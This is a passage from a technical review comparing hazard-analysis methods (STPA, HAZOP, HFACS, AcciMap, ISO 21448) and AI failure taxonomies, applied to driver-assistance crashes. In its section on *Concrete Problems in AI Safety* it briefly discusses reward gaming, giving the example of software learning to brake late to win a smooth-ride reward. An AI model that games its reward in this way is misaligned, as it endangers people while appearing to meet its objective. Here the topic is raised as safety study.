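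STPA resembles HAZOP in that its four categories of unsafe control action work as guidewords, but an STPA analyst applies them to commands within a control loop and then must explain each result using process models and feedback. Hawkins calls this last step the most challenging part of STPA, and says that it depends heavily on engineering knowledge and experience and has no systematic method. The questions added by France and Monkhouse are attempts to provide such a method.

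Some teams use both kinds of method. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-armed robot that holds patients with limited upper-body strength in position for breast X-rays, which staff can't do because of the radiation. The team looked for technical and procedural deviations with SHARD, a descendant of HAZOP that uses the guidewords omission, commission, early, late and value. They used STPA to look for unsafe actions arising from the way people interact with the robot. Many of the hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and misread system states, without any component failing. In response, the team wrote requirements that make safety depend less on people's timing and interpretation. The robot is still a prototype, so these hazards are predicted, not observed in a clinic, but the pattern is very similar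 to event (b).

### What the counts mean

In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) analysed a generic lane-centring feature for the US road safety agency NHTSA, using HAZOP, a functional form of FMEA, and STPA. For the HAZOP, they applied seven guidewords, such as "loss of function" and "incorrect direction", to 24 functions. According to Hawkins, they identified 113 hazardous malfunctions with the HAZOP and more than 1,000 unique causal factors with STPA.

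The two figures count different things, so the nine-to-one ratio between them should not be read as a win for STPA. One counts malfunctions and the other counts causal factors, which are reasons why something might go wrong, and one malfunction can have dozens of causes. The figures also depend on how finely the analysts divide the system. Seven guidewords and 24 functions give 168 combinations to consider. Splitting each function in two would give 336 without changing the car.

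The table of unsafe control actions above has the same problem. A5 and A8 describe almost the same event, and an analyst could merge them into one entry without losing information. Monkhouse's thesis lists 18 unsafe control actions for the highway assistant in the body and 17 in an appendix, because one entry about the timing of braking appears only in the body.

A longer list does not guarantee wider coverage either, since it can omit something important that a shorter one includes. Monkhouse's 17 entries cover loss of stability, which the much larger NHTSA study left out, while the NHTSA study examined sensor failures and interactions with other vehicle systems in more detail than hers. Because the two studies differ in scope, the comparison does not show which method is better.

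Long lists also take time to review. Becker and colleagues derived 73 safety requirements from their STPA, 47 of them functional and 26 additional. That is fewer than one requirement for every 13 causal factors, so many of the factors presumably share a remedy. A better way to compare two methods would be to give separate teams the same system description and the same amount of time, match their findings, and check which of the unmatched ones led to a design change.

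### Whether STPA fits learned components

STPA was developed around systems whose behaviour engineers had specified. Rismani and colleagues tested it on three systems based on machine learning: a linear regression model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They consulted people who worked on such systems, and for the insulin case they met monthly with two researchers over eight months. They found that STPA's concepts and steps carried over but needed adapting to models that are opaque, act autonomously or produce complex outputs. They published the adaptations as a guideline called PHASE.

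The study shows that people can carry out STPA on such systems, but it is weaker evidence that the results are complete, because it rests largely on the researchers' reflections on their own analyses. None of the three systems drives a car, but the finding that different kinds of AI cause difficulty at different stages is useful here. Unlike an image generator, the motorway assistant's automation has a short list of simple outputs, mainly steering and braking, so step 3 works much as it would for conventional software.

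For the car, the difficulty comes in step 4. An analyst can write that the perception software does not recognise a stopped vehicle, but cannot tell from the neural network which vehicles, angles or lighting conditions will cause this. One option is to treat the training data as a cause, as Monkhouse does in a scenario where engineers have trained the vision system on white and yellow lane markings and the car then meets red ones. This works only for gaps the analyst can imagine, and finding the rest requires tests and data from the road.

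Diemert and Weber extend STPA to software that changes itself while in use, and sort the changes into four types. Some have no effect on safety functions, and some come from a set of options that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions. Others are safe only in certain conditions, which the system must check before it switches. In the hardest type, engineers cannot show in advance that the options are safe, so the system has to assess them as it runs. A motorway assistant whose neural network stays fixed between updates does not adapt in this sense. But an update can change what the network recognises, so engineers should repeat step 4 after an update even if the control diagram stays the same.

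*Unsafe at any AUC* regards STAMP as a promising tool for AI but raises a more general concern. It argues that an analysis is valid only within the boundary it draws, and that the more detailed the model inside that boundary becomes, the more easily people mistake passing the analysis for being safe. It also addresses an older dispute about remedies. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that accidents arise from complexity, which suggests that an extra safeguard could make matters worse by adding complexity. The paper sides with Leveson, who replies that added controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. On this view, the best remedy is a redesign that eliminates the hazard.

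Leveson's reply depends on the model matching the car and its driver. In the control diagram for event (b), an arrow from the dashboard to the driver represents the message that lane centring has stopped. The arrow looks the same whether nearly every driver notices that message or hardly any do. An analyst can guard against this by recording, next to each arrow that a safety claim relies on, any evidence that the feedback works. For the dashboard message, that would be the share of drivers who noticed it within a second in a realistic test. If nobody has run such a test, the analyst should treat the feedback as missing.

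## Analysing the human side: accident models and driver error

An STPA table can record that the driver braked too late. To prevent another crash, the analyst also has to find out why a competent driver did so, and whether the reason lies in the driver, the car or the company that built it. Researchers in aviation and heavy industry had studied these questions for decades before driver assistance existed. Their models suit an individual driver fairly well, but the levels above the individual describe an employer, and most drivers aren't driving for one.

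### From dominoes to Swiss cheese

Early models attributed accidents mainly to people. Heinrich's Domino model, from the 1930s, describes an accident as a row of five falling dominoes. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, four of the five mainly treat the person as the cause, and one is called "fault of the person".

The psychologist James Reason called this the person approach and contrasted it with a system approach. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment. Some holes come from active failures, the unsafe acts of people at the front line. The rest come from latent conditions, which can go unnoticed for weeks or longer.

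In event (a), where the automation does not recognise a stopped vehicle, the slices include the perception software and the driver's attention and knowledge of what the assistant cannot do. Late braking is the active failure, and a training set with few images of stopped vehicles would be a latent condition.

The driver and the assistance system are not independent defences, since the driver's vigilance may fall as the software improves, and low sun can dazzle the driver and the camera together. The Swiss cheese picture can mislead an analyst here because its separate slices look independent. Multiplying the driver's miss rate by the system's assumes independence, which is not part of Reason's theory.

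### HFACS, level by level

Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, complained that Reason's theory never defines the holes. They developed their system, HFACS, to define them, using data from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, and later refined it with other military and civilian data. HFACS has four levels and 17 categories.

**Unsafe acts** are errors or violations. There are three kinds of error:

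- A skill-based error is a slip of attention, memory or technique in a practised task, such as failing to check the mirror.
- A decision error is an "honest mistake", in which the person carries out a plan that doesn't fit the situation.
- A perceptual error is a wrong response to a misleading or poor view of the world, such as misjudging a distance at night.

Violations are wilful. Routine violations, such as driving at 64 mph in a 55 mph zone, are habitual, and the authorities tolerate them. Exceptional violations are out of character, and nobody condones them.

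**Preconditions** are the reasons a person was likely to act unsafely. They fall into five categories. Three describe the person's condition: adverse mental states such as complacency, adverse physiological states such as illness, and physical or mental limitations, which include having less time than a person needs to react. The other two are poor crew coordination and arriving unfit for duty.

**Unsafe supervision** includes inadequate guidance or training, badly planned operations, failure to correct a known problem, and violations by supervisors. When a pilot commits a routine violation, the investigator should examine supervision to find out who let it continue.

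**Organisational influences** are the allocation of money, people and equipment, the working climate, and the procedures and schedules that govern daily work.

One of Shappell and Wiegmann's examples closely resembles event (b), the silent loss of lane centring in a bend. In 1972 an airliner's crew were investigating a burnt-out indicator light when someone accidentally disconnected the altitude hold. Nobody was watching the altitude, and the aircraft descended slowly into the Florida Everglades. Shappell and Wiegmann treat the crash as a failure of crew coordination, since one pilot should have kept flying while the others dealt with the light, but the driver of the hands-off car has no colleague to do this.

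The current military edition, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022), divides the categories into numbered "nano-codes". Investigators must work out what happened and why before choosing any codes, then support each one with a statement of the evidence.

### Rasmussen's AcciMap

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen doubted that analysts should break behaviour into acts and errors. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he starts from the fact that any job leaves people some choice about how and when to do things. Nobody writing instructions can foresee every local condition, so people almost never follow instructions to the letter. Civil servants can strike simply by working to rule, which means following their instructions exactly. After an accident, an investigator can therefore easily find someone who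 broke a rule by following normal practice.

Rasmussen looked instead at the pressures on behaviour. Management pushes for efficiency and workers look for the least effort, so everyday practice drifts towards the limit of what is safe. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, people in different departments had made separate decisions about the ship, the berths, the passenger numbers and the timetable, and none could see the combined effect. Rasmussen denied that accidents like this happen because independent failures coincide, which is how many people read the Swiss cheese model.

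AcciMap is the diagram that goes with this theory. *'Remixing Rasmussen'*, by Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues, describes six levels, from government policy through regulators and company management down to physical events, equipment and surroundings. The analyst places each decision or event at its level and draws arrows to whatever it influenced.

For event (a), an AcciMap might have at the top an approval test that does not include a stopped vehicle revealed by a lane change. A company could then release the assistant without collecting many images of such scenes. At the bottom, the car holds its speed while the driver waits for it to brake. The upper entries here are invented, and a real analyst would need documents from the company and the regulator to support such entries.

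AcciMap gives researchers a freedom that can make their analyses hard to repeat. Waterson and colleagues reviewed 26 AcciMap studies and found that 15 gave no details of how the researchers had built the diagram. Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied eight methods to the collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in March 2018. A paper on the comparison, also titled *Models and methods for collision analysis*, still recommends AcciMap for road investigations, together with an Actor Map that shows who was in a position to influence events. *Actor Map and AcciMap*, by Stanton and Salmon, explains that the two diagrams shift attention from the driver and pedestrian to the wider system.

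### When the driver has no employer

The Tempe case especially suits methods with upper levels for supervision and organisation, because the person behind the wheel was testing the car for a company. Lv, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors*, note that investigators found poor risk assessment and oversight in that case, as well as a distracted operator. Someone who buys the motorway assistant has no employer to oversee its use, so the table below suggests how an analyst could adapt HFACS.

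| HFACS topic | In a squadron or airline | For a private driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations | Breaking a rule that the organisation taught | Breaking a traffic law, or an instruction in a handbook the driver may never have opened |
| Crew coordination | Communication among people | Communication between driver and automation |
| Fitness for duty | Rest and alcohol rules set by the employer | The driver's own judgement, within the law |
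| Training | A record the investigator can inspect | Advice from a dealer or friend, or experience of a different car |
| Supervision | A commander or manager | Parts of the role fall to the manufacturer, the dealer, the police and the licensing authority |
| Organisation | The operator's employer | The manufacturer and the authorities that approve the car |

A handbook warning about a system's limit does not show that the driver knew about it. The U.S. Department of Defense makes the same point about its own personnel, saying that seeing a piece of information once is not the same as knowing it.

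As a supervisor, the manufacturer has less authority over the driver than a military commander has over a pilot, but far more over the machine. The category "failure to correct a known problem" still fits well. If the company has reports of its assistant missing stopped vehicles and decides not to change the software, an analyst can code that decision much as a military investigator would code a commander's decision to ignore a dangerous pilot.

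The original upper levels still apply to drivers of company cars and taxis, because they have employers. For private drivers, analysts have little practice to build on. Lv and colleagues find that road studies lag behind aviation and rail studies at the organisational level and concentrate more on driver behaviour. They also find that HFACS studies in general pay little attention to influences outside the organisation, which for a private driver include nearly everything above the second level.

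### What automation does to the driver

HFACS can classify a driver as complacent or confused but does not explain how automation makes drivers so. The classic explanation is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerned industrial control rooms. Designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, then rely on the same person to step in when the automation fails. That person has had little recent practice and must also monitor a process in which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge, citing earlier experiments, said that even a highly motivated person cannot do this effectively for more than about half an hour. The same loss of vigilance is likely on an empty motorway.

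Complacency is different, because a complacent driver may be wide awake. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) describes how people monitor a machine less closely when it has been consistently reliable and they have other things to do. The paper calls such over-reliance "misuse". It uses "disuse" for neglecting useful automation, often after too many false alarms, and "abuse" for automating a task without considering the effects on the people involved.

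These meanings conflict with those in ISO 21448, where abuse is something the driver does, whereas Parasuraman and Riley use the word for what designers and managers do. A driver in event (a) who watches the road but trusts the car to brake has misused the automation in their sense, though not clearly in the standard's. An analyst should record which meaning applies, since the choice affects who has to act on the finding.

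In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, which then stopped working. People who had understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do. The researchers thought this poorer understanding most likely came from the shift from actively working on the task to passively receiving the answers. If that holds for driving, keeping a driver's eyes on the road will not fully restore the understanding that came from steering.

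Automation can also leave the driver with false beliefs. Event (b) involves mode confusion, whereas the driver in event (a) has a poor mental model, meaning a wrong idea of what the assistant can do. Such ideas are common. In a survey of regular users by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2022), 53% of those with General Motors' hands-off Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating the car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. These figures measure drivers' comfort, not whether they looked away. The survey also cannot show that hands-off driving caused Super Cruise's higher figure, because different people buy these cars.

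A driver can deliberately misuse the system without holding any of these false beliefs. A driver who answers messages may know the rule and have found, over many journeys, that breaking it has no bad consequences. This is a routine violation in HFACS and a drift towards the boundary in Rasmussen's theory.

### Studies of drivers on the road

Field studies support parts of this account. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan and colleagues, 2021) reports a study that lent cars to 20 drivers in Massachusetts. Ten had a Volvo with adaptive cruise control and lane centring, and ten had a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control only. The researchers checked video for signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. By the end of the month, drivers using the Volvo's lane centring were more than twice as likely to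 show such signs as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

Ten drivers are too few for precise estimates. Taking both hands off the wheel broke the instructions in the Volvo, but the hands-off assistant permits it, so the factor of 12 doesn't apply to the assistant. The more important result is that the drivers supervised less by the end, when they had more experience, as Rasmussen's drift would predict. A one-afternoon test with new users would not show this change.

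Morando and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, examined 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off themselves. The drivers looked at the road less before doing so than afterwards, and did not compensate with longer glances ahead. Part of the difference may come from whatever made them take over, since a driver about to change lanes or leave the motorway has a reason to look. The researchers measured only where people looked, so we can learn little from the study about the driver in event (a), who is already looking at the road.

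None of this gives a failure rate for drivers in event (a). Drivers seldom encounter a stopped vehicle that the automation has missed, so a month-long study of a few dozen people will rarely include one.

### Coding event (a)

Suppose the driver sees the stopped vehicle, waits a second for the assistant to brake, and then brakes too late. The driver broke no rule, so the original HFACS classes this as an error rather than a violation. It is a decision error, because waiting was a plan that would have worked if the assistant had recognised the vehicle. If the driver had never noticed the vehicle, the failure would be a skill-based error. The car's data may look alike in both cases, so the classification could depend on the driver's memory of the two seconds before the collision.

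The military edition offers several codes for the same event.

| What the investigator finds | Code | Where a remedy would probably lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The driver braked too late | AE107, delayed a necessary action | With the driver |
| The driver relied too much on the automation | PC101, inattention | With the driver |
| The driver expected the car to brake and misread what it was doing | PC110, inaccurate expectation | In the design, since this is a universal limit of attention |
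| The car gave no warning | PE202, warning system issues | In the design |
| The automation did not recognise the vehicle | PE205, automated system created a hazardous condition | In the design |

PC101 and PC110 are alternatives. PC101 lists over-reliance on automation as a possible reason for inattention. Under the manual, investigators use PC110 instead when they believe that the person was limited in the ability to perceive the change. Their judgement about one driver's mind therefore decides whether the report describes a lapse or an ordinary human limit. A third candidate, overconfidence, requires strong evidence that the driver overestimated the car more than a reasonable person would have. That would be hard to show after an hour in which the car slowed correctly for every vehicle ahead.

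Even a full set of codes leaves out much of the event. The automation's miss appears only as a condition that affected a human act, although it came first and was just as necessary for the crash. The codes also do not show that the driver waited because the automation normally brakes, or that the driver had only 1.1 seconds to act. "Delayed a necessary action" suggests a slow driver, but a driver who reacted at an ordinary speed could also have run out of time. Lv and colleagues name automation dependency and misplaced trust among the patterns that HFACS represents poorly. A timeline would fill some of the gap, especially if the analyst sets the automation's unsafe control actions beside the driver's.

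### Whether coders agree

If two trained people give the same crash different codes, then counts of those codes mean little. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters for driver error because nearly every report contains some. If two coders each marked "unsafe act" in 90% of reports at random, they would agree on 82% of reports (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If two real coders mark it equally often and agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17, which is poor.

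The published evidence on the reliability of HFACS is mixed. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed earlier tests and concluded that most had found acceptable agreement. Wiegmann and Shappell had devised HFACS. Olsen and Shorrock (2010), in *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF safety classification system*, had air traffic controllers and other specialists use an Australian military version, and judged it unreliable for analysing incidents at that level. The versions and the coders differed, so both results may be right.

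Lv and colleagues suggest that the trouble arises partly because a single factor can belong to the individual, supervisory and organisational levels at once. Under the military manual, investigators should move on when a code becomes debatable and be willing to drop contentious ones. This keeps an investigation moving but may make the final codes look more settled than the discussion was. Analysts of driver assistance would also have to use adapted upper levels, like those in the table above, which nobody has tested for agreement between coders. They could have two people code a sample separately, then publish the kappa for each level and the cases on which the two coders differed.

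### The dispute over "human error"

Rasmussen and the HFACS paper both cite the figure that human error plays a part in 70% to 80% of accidents, but they interpret it differently. For Rasmussen, it mostly reflects how investigators work. They trace events back until they find a person who departed from a rule, and there nearly always is one. On this view, "human error" names the last event before the crash and explains very little.

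Shappell and Wiegmann accept much of this. They compare blaming accidents on aircrew error to telling patients that they are "sick" without looking for the disease, and they describe unsafe acts as only the last of several causes. They reply that the upper three levels of HFACS exist so that investigators look for causes beyond the pilot.

That answer is good for an air force, which can order its own commanders to hand over schedules and training records, but weaker for a private car. Police officers at the roadside can interview the driver and photograph the skid marks, but they can't tell how many stopped vehicles were in the training images. With evidence like that, an investigator will fill in the bottom of the form and leave the top blank, and a later reader may take the blanks to mean that the manufacturer did nothing wrong. The military version adds to the imbalance by requiring at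 least one individual precondition for every unsafe act but setting no minimum for supervision or organisation.

It would help to change the form slightly so that, for each upper level, investigators record a finding, state that they looked and found nothing, or enter "not investigated". If a database of driver-assistance crashes coded this way showed a high share of driver error and mostly "not investigated" at the upper levels, readers could see that the high share mainly reflected what the investigators had examined.

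## Analysing the AI side: failure taxonomies and system limits

The military codes for human error have only one entry for the automation's part in event (a): an automated system created a hazardous condition. That may be enough for an investigator studying the driver, but an engineer who has to prevent the next crash needs to know what the software got wrong, which circumstances on the road exposed the weakness, and where else it might appear. Carmakers have a standard for this work, ISO 21448, and researchers have built many taxonomies of AI failure. These taxonomies classify quite different things, and some are barely relevant to cars.

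### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. According to ISO (2022), the standard for faults, ISO 26262, assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. SOTIF analysts examine whether the intended function is itself safe.

They look for gaps in what the engineers asked for, such as unusual road signs that nobody listed, and for technical limits, such as the range of a sensor. ISO calls the gaps insufficiencies of specification and the limits performance insufficiencies. Either can lie dormant until a triggering condition activates it. For event (a), the chain from cause to harm runs like this:

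1. **Triggering condition:** the car ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped vehicle.
2. **Performance insufficiency:** the perception network cannot reliably recognise a stopped vehicle that comes into view this way.
3. **Output insufficiency** (ISO's term for the wrong output of one element): the network labels the vehicle as drivable road.
4. **Hazardous behaviour:** the car holds its speed.
5. **Harm:** the driver does not brake in time, and the car hits the vehicle.

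If the car relies on its camera alone, the network's weakness leads directly to the hazardous behaviour and is a single-point insufficiency. Suppose the car also has radar, but the radar software ignores stationary objects so that the car doesn't brake for every sign and bridge. The crash then requires both weaknesses, which ISO calls a multiple-point insufficiency. An engineer who retrained only the camera network would leave the radar's weakness in place when the camera misreads another scene.

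With learned software it is often unclear whether a gap lies in the specification or the performance. The training examples serve partly as the specification, so a missing kind of example could count as either. One workable test is whether anyone wrote a requirement for scenes like this one. If nobody did, the engineers should write it before they retrain the network, or they will have nothing to test the new version against. (ISO/PAS 8800, a later document, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.)

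### Direct and indirect misuse

ISO divides misuse into direct and indirect, according to its causal role. Direct misuse can itself set off the hazardous behaviour. For example, a driver might switch on a motorway feature in a city, where the car does not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse does not affect what the automation does, but makes the result harder to control or the injuries worse. ISO's example is a driver who falls asleep while using a hands-free Level 2 highway assistant.

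ISO also works through the example of a car with a system very similar to the motorway assistant and a camera that monitors the driver. Harm occurs only if something on the road makes the car follow a wrong path while the driver is not paying attention and something else, such as sunglasses, stops the camera from detecting the inattention.

Much less has to go wrong for event (a) to occur, since the driver is watching the road. The driver's one-second wait for the car to brake might still count as indirect misuse, because ISO accepts that overconfidence in the system can lead to misuse. But ISO also recognises that a function can behave as its developer intended and still not match what the driver expects, which describes the wait better. The classification affects the remedy. An analyst who records misuse will probably ask for stricter monitoring, which cannot detect a mistaken belief, while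 one who records a mismatch of expectations will look at what the car shows the driver.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 also divides driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. The examples below are for the motorway assistant.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known** | The car ahead slows gradually and the assistant follows | Worn lane markings defeat lane centring in a bend |
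| **Unknown** | A harmless mix of weather and traffic that nobody has tried | Event (a), if nobody has tested or thought of it |

Developers try to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas. For known scenarios, they can test the car, change the design or restrict where the feature works. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios through long road trials, simulation and reports from cars already sold, but they cannot prove that they have found them all. The 2022 edition added a clause on the period after sale.

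The borders between the areas also move. The driver's two-second delay, which leads to a 74 km/h collision in event (a), is harmless at a lower speed. At 72 km/h (20 metres per second), the car travels 40 metres during the delay and another 25 while braking, so it stops with 25 of the 90 metres to spare. "Stopped vehicle revealed by a lane change" therefore covers many scenarios, and a developer who tested it only at 72 km/h could record it as known and safe. An entry is useful only if it states the range of speeds and distances tested, and the software version.

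### Accurate outputs that are unsafe

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, sort the outputs of a single learned component. They separate accuracy from safety. An output is accurate if it lies within set bounds of a reference, such as the true distance to a lane line. It is unsafe if it crosses a threshold that engineers derive from the safety of the whole vehicle. They also separate expected performance, which is at least as good as in validation, from behaviour that nobody anticipated or saw there. This gives four "hazard contribution modes":

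- **Expected and accurate:** a lane-keeping network correctly measures the distance to a lane marking, but a road crew has removed that marking, and the car drifts into the next lane.
- **Expected with error:** small errors from the sensors and their placement make a lane line seem farther away than it is, and the car steers over it.
- **Unexpected and accurate:** an unmanned aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, which earned the best reward in training, although the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right.
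- **Unexpected with error:** a network with good average scores misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background.

For the expected failure modes, Smith and colleagues mainly recommend prevention through better training data and objectives. For the unexpected ones, they rely more on redundant components and on monitors that check outputs as the car drives. Their examples are illustrations, and they have no data on how often each mode occurs.

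Whether an event counts as "expected" depends on how closely someone looked at the validation results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network misses 100 of 5,000 stopped vehicles in validation, or 2%. Of the 5,000, 50 came into view through a lane change, and the network missed 20 of those, or 40%. A team that had split the results by scene would have expected event (a), while a team that reported only the average would call it unexpected.

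### Taxonomies of incidents, products and road conditions

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving any kind of AI. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposes labelling each incident with the system's goal, the methods it uses and the technical causes of its failure. Annotators start with the goal, which is nearly always public. They then retrieve earlier incidents with the same goal and use these and expert knowledge to infer the likely methods and causes.

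The first trial covered 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. Each incident received an average of 3.78 causes, and just over half of all labels were marked "potential" rather than "known". Recording that uncertainty is good practice, but using old labels to suggest new ones could spread an early wrong guess through a whole class of incidents. For a collection of driving crashes, the goal label is almost useless because it would nearly always be the same. The cause labels, such as "distributional bias", are useful as hypotheses for the manufacturer to check.

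*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 to classify the ways AI products fail to work. Its groups are impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a person's face; engineering failures; failures after deployment; and communication failures, such as overstated capabilities. Software can follow a motorway lane, so the first group can be dropped for driver assistance, though a person may not be able to supervise the system for hours. Communication failures matter a great deal, because overstated claims encourage drivers to wait for the car to brake.

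Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024), in *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, classify the things that can cause trouble for an automated vehicle. They drew on 588 crash records, news stories and personal experience to arrive at three categories with 15 classes. The first division is between the car itself, including its driver, and everything outside it. The taxonomy is a good prompt list for triggering conditions. However, the part about the car groups broken sensors and worn-out components with software threats and the driver's attention. The car industry's standards assign these to different analyses, so an analyst would have to sort those entries again before assigning the work.

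### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an older list of five problems that still influences how people discuss AI failure. Smith and colleagues describe these problems as failure modes with a focus on reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards by trial and error. The five are harmful side effects, gaming the reward, oversight that takes too many resources to apply to every decision, unsafe exploration, and distributional shift, in which conditions in use differ from those in training.

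Unsafe exploration hardly applies to the motorway assistant, because its network stays fixed between updates and does not experiment on the road. Reward gaming could matter during development, for instance if engineers rewarded a smooth ride so heavily that the software learned to brake late. Distributional shift matters most and takes several forms. The inputs may change, as when stopped vehicles appear from behind other cars more often than they did in training. The relationship between input and correct output may also change, as in roadworks where yellow lines override white ones. Training on more images of ordinary white lines would not help with either of these changes.

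### A taxonomy of driver-assistance limits

Most of these schemes cover AI in general or cars that drive themselves. A taxonomy from 2025 deals with Level 2 driver assistance and has four dimensions:

- **Source of uncertainty:** the environment, or interaction with other traffic.
- **Operational domain:** perception and planning, or control of the vehicle.
- **Constraint mechanism:** external, such as fog that hides an object, or internal, such as software that detects a lorry but does not classify it as an obstacle.
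- **Cue type:** what the driver could notice, either before the system reaches its limit or once it has done so.

The first three dimensions have two values each, which gives eight types. The fourth is unusual in AI taxonomies because it concerns what the person in the car can perceive. In event (a), the clearest cue is that the car does not brake, but by the time the driver notices this, much of the margin has gone. An earlier cue is the car ahead changing lane, and drivers could learn to cover the brake when they see it.

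The developers tried the scheme on 36 Tesla crashes from a Wikipedia list and on 20 of 3,122 incident reports from the US road safety agency. They discarded 1,217 reports as duplicates and 1,282 for lacking a narrative. The exclusions they list leave 58 reports, so they presumably dropped another 38 because they described the limitation in too little detail. One researcher classified every case with help from AI tools, and nobody has measured whether a second person would classify them the same way.

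Of the Tesla crashes, 64% were classified as Type 6, which is defined as a traffic interaction with an internal limit on perception and planning. The results text instead describes Type 6 as environmental and external, which is the definition of Type 1. This looks like a mistake, since the same sentence also mentions trouble recognising other road users. A reader who relied on that description would blame fog or glare for crashes in which the software misread another vehicle. In the US reports, Type 1 was the largest group, at 35% (7 cases). Neither percentage estimates how often such failures happen, because the cases in one set were selected by publicity and those in the other by the quality of the narrative.

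Two of the 20 US cases fitted none of the taxonomy's types. Both were sudden lane departures on quiet highways, with nothing outside the car to explain them. Event (b) would look much the same to an outsider. The taxonomy requires a source of uncertainty outside the car, so it cannot classify an event without one. Phantom braking, in which a car brakes for no visible reason, raises the same difficulty, although none of the analysed cases involved it.

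An STPA analyst can classify phantom braking with a vehicle close behind as A2 in the table of unsafe control actions, whatever its cause. It therefore makes sense to classify the behaviour first and the cause later, with "cause unknown" as a permitted entry.

### Why test vehicles disengage

California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report each disengagement, which is when the automation stops driving or the test driver takes over. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), written for the US Department of Transportation, classified the causes of disengagements using 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023.

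| Cause | Both years | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction of what other road users will do | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| Planning | 21% | 30% | 9% |
| System (hardware and software) | 17% | 11% | 24% |
| Perception | 17% | 21% | 12% |
| Control | 11% | 6% | 17% |
| Localization | 9% | 11% | 6% |
| Outside the automation | 1% | 2% | 1% |

One company, Apple, filed most of the reports attributed to prediction, so they are little evidence that prediction is the weakest part of automated driving. Apple filed 73% of all reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023, and it attributed 25% and then 60% of its own to prediction. That comes to about 3,400 of the roughly 3,500 prediction reports. Without Apple, prediction would account for around 2% of the total.

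The reports also repeat many of the same descriptions. There are only 4% as many distinct descriptions as reports, so each description covers 27 reports on average, and a coder who misreads a common one puts hundreds of reports in the wrong category. This repetition also affects tests of automatic coding. When Khan and colleagues had a large language model assign the categories, it matched the human coding for 95% of all the 2023 reports but at best 78% of the distinct descriptions.

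The choice of categories also matters. Khan and colleagues review a study of reports from 2014 to 2018 in which planning was the largest category, at 35%, and prediction had no separate category. The study excluded about 147,000 of nearly 160,000 disengagements because two companies' descriptions hardly varied.

Even perfect figures would not apply directly to the motorway assistant. The test vehicles were at Levels 3 to 5, and many drove on city streets with junctions and pedestrians. Trained test drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements, under instructions to take over if in any doubt. Owners have no such instructions and, as the field studies suggest, supervise less with experience. Companies also decide for themselves what to report. Waymo, for example, simulates what would have happened without the intervention and leaves out the harmless cases. Most importantly for event (a), a disengagement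 report exists only if somebody or something intervened. A miss that a test driver would catch and report may end in a crash or leave no record in a customer's car.

Another study that Khan and colleagues review examined over 2,500 reports from 2021 and attributed 69% to functional insufficiencies and 14% to faults. This finding may carry over better to driver assistance because it does not depend on dividing the software into modules. The exact ratio would differ, but it supports the case for also analysing hazards that arise when nothing is broken.

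### Classifying the miss in event (a)

The table below places the automation's half of event (a) in each scheme.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Where event (a) goes | What could change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO | Causes within one function | Performance insufficiency, triggered by the lane change | Whether anyone had specified such scenes |
| Smith and colleagues | Outputs of a learned component | Unexpected with error | Whether validation had shown such misses |
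| Pittaras and McGregor | Reported incidents | Distributional bias, marked "potential" | Access to the training data |
| Raji and colleagues | Ways AI products fail | Robustness issue | Evidence of overstated capabilities |
| 2025 taxonomy | Limits of driver assistance | Type 6 | Whether the view was clear |
| Khan and colleagues | Causes of disengagement | Perception, inaccurate object detection | Logs of what the software detected |

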